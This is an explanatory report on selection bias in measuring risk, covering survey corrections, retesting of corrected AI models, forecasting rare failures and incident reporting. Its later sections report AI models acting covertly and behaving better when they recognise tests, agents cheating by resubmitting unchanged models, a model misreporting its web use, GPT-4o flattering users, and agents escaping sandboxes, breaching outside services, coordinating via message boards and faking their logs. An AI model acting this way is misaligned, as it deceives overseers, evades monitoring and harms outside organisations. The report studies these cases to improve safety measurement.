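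The value of k has to come from outside the survey, for example from another town where inspectors later tested everyone. Clark and Houle's sensitivity tests instead compared different ways of building the selection model. The versions mostly gave similar answers, but this doesn't show that their shared assumptions about how selection works are correct.

### Testing a random sample of those who did not respond

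In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed following up a random sample of the people who had not answered a mailed questionnaire, by sending interviewers to see them. (The "Hansen-Hurwitz estimator" in Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* is a separate method, for samples drawn with replacement.)

In the town, 8,000 homes did not volunteer. Inspectors pick 400 of them at random, visit each one and find 35 hazardous. Each of the 400 represents 20 homes that did not volunteer, while the volunteers represent only themselves:

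(40 + 20 × 35) / 10,000 = 7.4%

The 95% interval, about 5.2% to 9.6%, is wider than the one from post-stratification, but it contains the true rate. The analyst also no longer needs pipe records or a theory about why people volunteer.

The method depends on inspectors getting into nearly all of the 400 homes. Suppose 100 owners refuse and inspectors find 26 hazardous homes among the other 300. The town's rate is 5.6% if all 100 uninspected homes are safe and 25.6% if all are hazardous. This range is wide, but it is a quarter as wide as Manski's bounds without the visits, and all of it is above the 5% limit. Random error could still bring the lower end below 5%. Because refusals widen the range, the town would do better to spend its money on repeated visits to the 400 homes than on a larger follow-up with more refusals.

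### How much error was left when the truth was known?

In a few cases, corrections can be checked against election results or official records. The Dutch web polls of 2006 were wrong even after statistical adjustment. Two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination still overestimated uptake by at least 14 percentage points after their organisers had weighted them to match the adult population on characteristics such as age and sex. Vaccinated people were evidently more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age and sex, just as people in safe homes in the invented town were more likely to volunteer than people in hazardous homes with the same pipes.

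These comparisons measure the error after correction. To know how much the weights helped, we would need the error before it as well.

Winship and Mare report that LaLonde and Maynard tested methods closely related to Heckman's against randomised experiments. The experiments had measured the effect of job training programmes on wages, and LaLonde and Maynard tried to recover that effect from data on people who had not been assigned at random. These methods came closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression did. But their estimates often still differed substantially from those results, and they changed with the choice of variables in the selection equation. The samples were small, so random error accounts for some of the difference.

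None of these checks involved a cleaned site or a patched program, but they suggest that a correction based on recorded characteristics is likely to leave some of the error, and possibly most of it, when the hazard itself affects who takes part.

### Comparison of the methods

The last column gives the result for the town when hazardous homes volunteer half as often. The true rate is 7.4%.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Likely failure | Result |
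|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Each group's true share of homes | Volunteers are typical of their group | Hazardous homes hold back within groups | 4.0% |
| Multilevel regression and post-stratification | True size of every small group | The same, and the model describes how groups differ | The model misses a pattern, such as a peak in one period of construction | 4.0% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Characteristics of all homes | The estimated chances of volunteering are right, and none is zero | A few homes get enormous weights, or hazard affects volunteering | 4.0% |
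| Doubly robust estimate | Characteristics of all homes | Either the predictions or the weights are right | Both are wrong for the same reason | 4.0% |
| Heckman's selection model | Characteristics of all homes, and a variable that affects only volunteering | The unrecorded causes follow the assumed distribution | The variable also affects hazard, or most homes are missing | Not calculated |
| Declustering | Sample locations | Samples are typical of their cell | Inspectors choose the worst or best spots within cells | Not calculated |
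| Preferential sampling model | Sample locations and a map of the area | Sampling density depends on hazard in the assumed way | Gaps in the map have another cause | Not calculated |
| Manski's bounds | Number of untested homes | None about who volunteers | The range is too wide to decide anything | 0.4% to 80.4% |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range for the strength of selection | The range includes the true value | The analyst chooses too narrow a range | 4.0% to 12.7% for k from 1 to 0.25 |
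| Random follow-up | Tests at a random sample of homes that did not volunteer | Nearly all of them take part | Owners refuse again | 7.4%, give or take 2.2 points |

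## Does retesting a corrected AI model show how much risk remains?

Developers usually correct an AI model in a cycle. Testers look for requests that make the model misbehave, such as a disguised question about making a poison. Developers then train the model to respond to those requests properly, or add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or replies. Then they run the same or similar tests again.

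Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a month and misbehaves in 10,000 of them, or 0.1%. Testers collect 200 requests that make it fail. Users seldom write anything like them, so such requests cause only 500 of the 10,000 monthly failures. After retraining, the model fails on 2 of the 200 requests, so its failure rate on the known cases drops from 100% to 1%. Even if it improves just as much on every similar request from users, monthly failures fall only from 10,000 to 9,505, or from 0.1% to 0.095% of all conversations.

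### Which cases to test again

Retraining may also help with requests that nobody collected. Suppose another 1,500 of the monthly failures come from variants, which are the collected requests in different words, and 40% of these still fail after the fix. Suppose also that the other 8,000 failures are of different kinds, and 95% of them remain. The table shows how many of the old model's failures the new model would repeat in four sets of cases.

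| Cases tested again | Share that still fail | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The original 200 requests | 1% | Whether the model still fails on the known requests |
| Variants of them | 40% | Whether the fix depends on the wording |
| A held-out test, half variants and half other kinds | 67.5% | Whether the fix extends to cases that nobody used to make it |
| All failures in real use | 82% | The residual risk |

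The held-out result depends on what the test includes, so it can be far from the failure rate in real use. A random sample of real conversations avoids this bias but must be large. Developers would expect about 100 failures in 100,000 conversations before the fix and 82 in the same number after it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. With a million conversations before and a million after, the improvement would be clear.

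### Models that recognise a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make OpenAI's o3 model take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about a written set of principles before acting. In test situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

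This is better evidence than rerunning the original cases would be. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think anyone is testing it.

Tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of traditional test, including the anti-scheming tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests. It said the same of only 5.4% of real conversations, many of which came from users informally trying out the model.

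A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's reasoning. In two groups of tests for misbehaviour, the model explicitly considered that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would check or grade its work in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. These figures are for a later model than o3, so they don't show how much of o3's improvement came from awareness of being tested.

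Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, whether or not it recognises a test. After retraining it misbehaves 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.25%

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in real use is

0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 4.8%

The tests show a 40-fold improvement, but misbehaviour in real use has only halved. This is selection bias, because situations that the model recognises as tests are common in the sample and rare in real use. Tests could also overstate the remaining risk, if a model took more risks in a test because it treated the situation as a game.

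### Held-out tests and the choice of a winner

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to correct small models by retraining them. Each model had one of ten known failings, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

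For each failing, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They knew the names of the benchmarks but could not see the questions. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the retraining had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% would therefore score 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on only some benchmarks.

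Chen and colleagues held out one more benchmark for each failing and did not tell the agents about it. The method with the best overall score also beat the uncorrected model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failings. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests mattered.

They then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so its scores for the chosen methods were no longer independent evidence, as they acknowledge. For an independent test, they used Petri, an automated tool that holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in these conversations for almost every failing, and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

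The best of many scores tends to be too high, for the same reason that very high lead readings tend to fall on a second test. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150. If all 150 were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

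In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how any of the corrected models behaved in real use.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that they had made a model safe. Chen and colleagues reply that this danger is greatest where people have to judge the work, whereas their own experiment used fixed tests. That is a reasonable answer for the ten failings they studied, but nobody can write a benchmark for unknown failings,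 which Chen and colleagues list among the problems still to solve.

A correction can also improve most behaviour while making the worst failures more common. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an update to an AI agent already in use, after which the agent's overall quality score rose by 0.2 standard deviations but its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The comparison covers only two batches of conversations before the update and two after, so other changes at the time could explain both results.

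### Old failures compared with ordinary conversations

Williams and colleagues measured how well a retest on known failures predicts what happens after release. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared this set with a random sample of recent conversations, in which they deleted everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies, and after release the same grader assessed real conversations with the new model.

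For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 54% of cases, little better than chance. The ordinary conversations correctly predicted it in 92% of the same cases. This comparison covers only content that OpenAI prohibits, such as sexual content, because the challenging prompts don't test for other misbehaviour.

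The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had changed the method after the model's release. Across three releases, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off. If every prediction were a tenth of the measured rate, the correlation would still be perfect.

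The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

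The simulation was also not much better than assuming that the rates of misbehaviour would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it did better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The simulation was more useful when the rates changed substantially, which is when developers most need a prediction.

The measured rates exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Developers who compared one week before a fix with one week after it could mistake ordinary variation for an improvement.

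Outside researchers rarely have access to such records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Old, volunteered conversations still gave a rough idea of the rates, at least for the company whose chatbot had produced them.

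Agents that run programs and use the internet are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on how other systems respond. For agents that write code, the researchers had a second model imitate those responses. When the second model was given past records and a copy of the code, a third model could no longer distinguish simulated work from real work, and picked the simulation as real 49.5% of the time. But the third model might have missed differences that would matter to the agent.

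### Forecasting failures that no test has triggered

If a kind of failure occurs in 0.003% of conversations, developers who sample 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, as OpenAI notes and the 3/n rule implies. If it occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring near misses. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Let p be the probability that one reply to a given request is harmful. The researchers convert p into a score,

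score = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the score of the most dangerous request in a set of n should rise in a straight line with log n:

highest score ≈ A + B × log n

They fit A and B to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to larger numbers of requests, n. Along that line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

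Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, and the method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Estimated p for the most dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
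| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

Developers who had tested only 1,000 requests, perhaps without seeing a harmful reply, would learn that a million requests would probably include a much more dangerous one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, based on a normal distribution of scores, were too low 72% of the time.

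Some forecasts missed by much more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than 2 percentage points.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the tests, but popular models receive billions. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Even if requests stay the same, a small test can miss a rare but dangerous kind. If one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably defeats the model's training, a test of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including the phrase. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores could not be used to detect it.

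Developers who use this method after a fix need to draw a new sample of requests. If they trained the model on the ten most dangerous requests and then measured those ten again, they would be extrapolating from cases they had just fixed.

### Why developers expect fixes to carry over

A fix is more likely to work on unseen cases if it removes a cause that many failures share. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes a new model, used internally for tasks that took hours or days, that got round restrictions in ways earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the model to remember them, the model followed its restrictions for longer.

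After pausing access to the model, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company also says better results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, which is the strongest reason to expect such fixes to carry over. But it published no figures to support this, and the replay only retested the original cases.

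By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards. That observation covered one model in limited internal use, and the next serious failure was discovered elsewhere.

### OpenAI's incidents from July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did this by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure while running with reduced safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services.

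OpenAI paused the affected work and examined each project before letting it resume. It strengthened network controls and monitoring, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back.

OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July incident. The test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra model never did. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, a true rate of 3% would be consistent with seeing no attempts. Because OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, it is closer to a test on variants of that incident than to a sample of everything Astra might do.

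On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet by a different route. It was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the controls on the system that looks up internet addresses and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI says in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

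OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not resume training this particular model, even though the training already penalised what the agent had done. That penalty had not prevented the behaviour.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient. That is a fair judgement of the controls as a whole, because one counterexample disproves the claim that a model cannot reach the internet. But the incident doesn't show that the July repairs failed on the route they were meant to close. It also provides little evidence about Astra's test result, since the reports don't name Astra as the model involved.

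We also can't tell from one recurrence whether the risk rose or fell. If such events happen independently at a steady rate, seeing one in a given period gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number. To compare the risk before and after the July repairs, we would also need to know how many agents ran in each period, for how long and with what opportunities to escape.

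The count of one was too low. OpenAI looked further and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The monitoring system had rated some of them as less serious than the company expected. In some cases, reviewers had assumed an attempt failed because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the isolated system.

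OpenAI has since added two independent controls, either of which should block the September route. If each stopped 99% of attempts and they failed independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 would get through. If they tended to miss the same attempts, as many as 1 in 100 could get through.

OpenAI does not claim to have found every weakness. It expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Before resuming training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Fixing those flaws reduced the risk, but the number found doesn't show how many remain, since the agents probably found the easiest ones first.

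The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings in October.

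## What can user feedback and incident reports say about harm from deployed AI?

Developers who have corrected a model can also look at what happens when people use it. They can draw on users' ratings and complaints, conversations that users agree to share, public databases of AI incidents, and companies' own accounts of what went wrong, but each of these sources leaves out some people or events.

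| Source | Who or what is missing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Most users, especially those who found the reply acceptable | Too many dissatisfied users, but too little harm of a kind that users like |
| Complaints | People who never notice the harm, and people harmed by someone else's use of AI | Too little harm |
| Conversations shared by consent | People with private or confidential conversations | Too little harm, if those conversations go wrong more often |
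| Public incident databases | Harm that no journalist or researcher wrote about | Too little harm, and too large a share of dramatic failures |
| Developers' disclosures | Incidents that the company missed, judged minor or kept to itself | Too little harm |

Doctors fail to report most of the side effects of medicines, and chatbot users may be less able to report harm. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal, the tenant may miss it without learning why. Someone who loses money to a scam written with AI may not know that AI was involved, or which company made it.

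Data shared by consent can understate harm even if the people who share are typical users in other respects. Suppose 20% of conversations are about sensitive matters, and 5% of those go wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The true overall rate is 1.8%. If only 4% of shared conversations are sensitive, the rate in the shared data is about 1.2%.

Incident databases depend heavily on news coverage. After one widely publicised failure, reporters look for others like it, so the number of entries can rise while the number of failures stays the same.

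### Correcting chatbot ratings

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, but few people click them. Annoyed users are more likely to click than users who got a useful answer, so the share of clicks that are thumbs-up tends to make a chatbot look worse than it is.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this error and tried to correct it. They used a public dataset of AI replies that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They treated a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user, which made 62.5% of the replies satisfactory. They sorted the replies into 18 topics, such as coding and creative writing, then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the replies.

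In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users left a rating. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave one, by a factor that varied by topic up to a chosen maximum. When that maximum was 10, 26% of the ratings were positive, 36 points below the true figure.

Post-stratification, which weights each topic by its true share of conversations, raised the satisfaction estimate only to about 38%, because dissatisfied users were over-represented within topics too. Four other models were more elaborate but used no outside knowledge of which users leave ratings, and their estimates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. One of them overestimated satisfaction, at 85%.

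The ratings alone can't give the answer. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 50 click thumbs-up and 100 click thumbs-down. Let q be the share of users who were satisfied, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Then

q × r₊ = 0.05 and (1 − q) × r₋ = 0.10

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Each row of this table fits the 150 clicks perfectly.

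| Satisfied users (q) | Satisfied users who rate (r₊) | Dissatisfied users who rate (r₋) | Ratio r₋ / r₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 80% | 6.25% | 50% | 8 |

With a million users and the same proportions, all three rows would still fit. If the analyst knows the ratio, k, only one answer remains:

q = 0.05k / (0.05k + 0.10)

Morandi and Viswanathan's most successful model adds this kind of knowledge. Its starting assumptions are that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. Both figures can vary between topics. The model includes no specific assumption about how many users are satisfied. The table gives the error of the raw ratings and of this model, in percentage points.

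| Maximum ratio in the simulation | Error of the raw ratings | Error of the informed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a raw error of 25 to 43 points across this range, but its detailed results start at 2.5 points. The first row matters because a developer doesn't know which row applies. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave ratings, the correction makes the estimate worse.

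The test also favoured the informed model, because its assumed 7% is exactly the middle of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulation drew the response rates of satisfied users. A real developer would have to estimate that figure. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating it from the number of clicks by assuming that half of users are satisfied. In the example of 150 clicks, that gives a ratio of 2, but if 80% of users are satisfied, the ratio is 8. They reply that their model allows a wide range around each starting figure, which helps if satisfaction is near half. A ratio of 8 would be well outside the model's typical range of 1.4 to 4.6.

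In all 50 repetitions at a maximum ratio of 10, the model's 95% interval contained the true figure. The intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, from roughly 1,700 ratings. A developer could get about the same precision by having people accurately grade 23 randomly chosen conversations.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on simulated users who always rated honestly, and used GPT-4's scores in place of human judgement. They also left out the 49% of replies that did not fit any topic, and a chatbot may well do worst on unusual requests. They cite a real deployment in which the raw ratings put quality at 34% and the "recovered" figure was 83%, but the higher figure appears to come from a correction rather than an independent measurement. The simulation therefore shows how large the bias could be and why outside knowledge is necessary, but not how large it is for any actual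 chatbot.

### A fault that users liked

Users' approval can also hide a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The model generally did well on standard tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version. The trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy,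 and the company decided to trust the trial users.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training, as one of the signals for which replies were better. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed. User ratings are a poor test of a model trained on them, because the model may have learned to win approval without giving better answers.

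A larger trial would not have solved the problem. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that they plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The old version advises them all to see a doctor first, and 50 like the answer. The new version praises their independence, and 80 like it. Everyone leaves a rating, so the ratings measure approval without selection bias. Yet approval rises by 30 percentage points while the advice becomes more dangerous.

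The expert testers came closer to finding the fault, and OpenAI reasonably concluded that it should have paid more attention to them. But people remember this case because the update failed. To know how much weight to give testers' unease, OpenAI would also have to count the updates that felt slightly wrong to them and turned out to be harmless.

User feedback was more useful after the release. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use, including feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Feedback had given a misleading average in a small trial, but it still helped the company notice an unexpected problem. Pilots' reports can similarly reveal a new hazard without showing how common it is.

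OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release checks and said it would let testers' judgement block a release even when ratings are good. It also proposed an extra trial phase before launch for users who want to give feedback. Those users would be another self-selected sample, and enthusiasts may be more forgiving than later users.

### How long incidents stay hidden

Anyone who used ChatGPT in late April 2025 could see its flattery, but when a model misbehaves inside a company, outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them or the victim notices.

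The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 became public quickly because the company noticed it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack with OpenAI's own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

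Other incidents took months to become public. Mission Local reports that on 4 September, Reuters tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. In July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and got into three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The faulty tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

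| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Reuters, 4 September | More than 3 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | In tests going back to April | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to 4 months |

Three incidents are too few to establish a typical delay. They are also a biased sample, because the table can't include incidents that are still secret and so have no disclosure date. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than in these cases.

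Reporting delays can make a fix look successful even if it did nothing. Suppose a company's agents cause 10 incidents every month. Three become public in the same month, three a month later, three two months later, and one never does. At the end of June, the public count is 9 for April, 6 for May and 3 for June. If the company had tightened its controls at the end of April, the change would appear to have cut incidents by two-thirds by June, although there were still 10 a month.

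Epidemiologists face the same problem with late reports of disease, and they correct for it by dividing each recent count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by then. Here a third of the incidents that eventually become public do so in the first month, and two-thirds do so by the end of the second. Dividing gives 3 / (1/3) = 9 for June and 6 / (2/3) = 9 for May, which removes the false decline. This correction doesn't count the incident that never becomes public, and it works only if the delays stay the same.

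Reporting delays probably changed in July 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the OpenAI case (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If one company's admission prompted the others to look for incidents or disclose them, the cluster of announcements is weak evidence of when the incidents happened.

The first account of an incident can also be incomplete. In August, OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards (Fortune, 2026). A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. An incident database that copied the July announcement would have understated what happened.

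That investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. Even if the findings are accurate for those 18 days, they give no estimate of what the agents did earlier.

Some records were false even within the sampling frame, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If agents are more likely to alter the record when they have broken a rule, the missing entries are not missing at random, and a search of the logs would find honest mistakes more easily than concealed ones.

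### Driverless-car crash reports

Compulsory reporting has a longer history in road safety. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving cars that drive themselves or have advanced driver assistance. But companies can report only the crashes they know about. An operator of driverless taxis monitors its fleet with cameras, sensors and staff, while a manufacturer whose customers own the cars may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or someone complains.

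Suppose a taxi company's cars crash 100 times in 10 million miles and the company detects 95 of those crashes, while a manufacturer's cars crash 150 times over the same distance and the manufacturer detects 60. Each reports every crash it detects. The manufacturer's cars crash 50% more often but look safer, because it reports 60 crashes and the taxi company reports 95.

If the analyst knows what share of incidents each company detects, dividing the number it reports by that share gives the true total: 95 / 0.95 = 100 and 60 / 0.4 = 150. The share has to come from records the company doesn't write. For example, if police files list 50 crashes of the manufacturer's cars and the company reported 20 of those, it appears to detect 40%. Like other capture–recapture estimates, the corrected total may be too low, in this case because serious crashes are more likely to reach both the police and the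 company.

Analysts can instead compare only crashes that set off an airbag, which companies are unlikely to miss. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes minor crashes and leaves fewer to count. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires another adjustment, because many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Counting every scrape in a driverless taxi's records but only police-reported crashes for human drivers would make the taxi look more dangerous than it is compared with human drivers.

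Crash analysts can also divide the number of crashes by miles driven. The corresponding figure for AI agents would be something like hours of work with access to outside systems.

### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

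The definition leaves out most of what could go wrong. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits it to these events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
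- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Even if GPT-4o met that threshold, the law would probably not have covered its flattering update, because encouraging someone's worst impulses is not by itself on this list.

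Mission Local reports that an official of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable but doubtful that the clause applied, partly because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding that agents faked their logs makes deception easier to establish, but it doesn't settle whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

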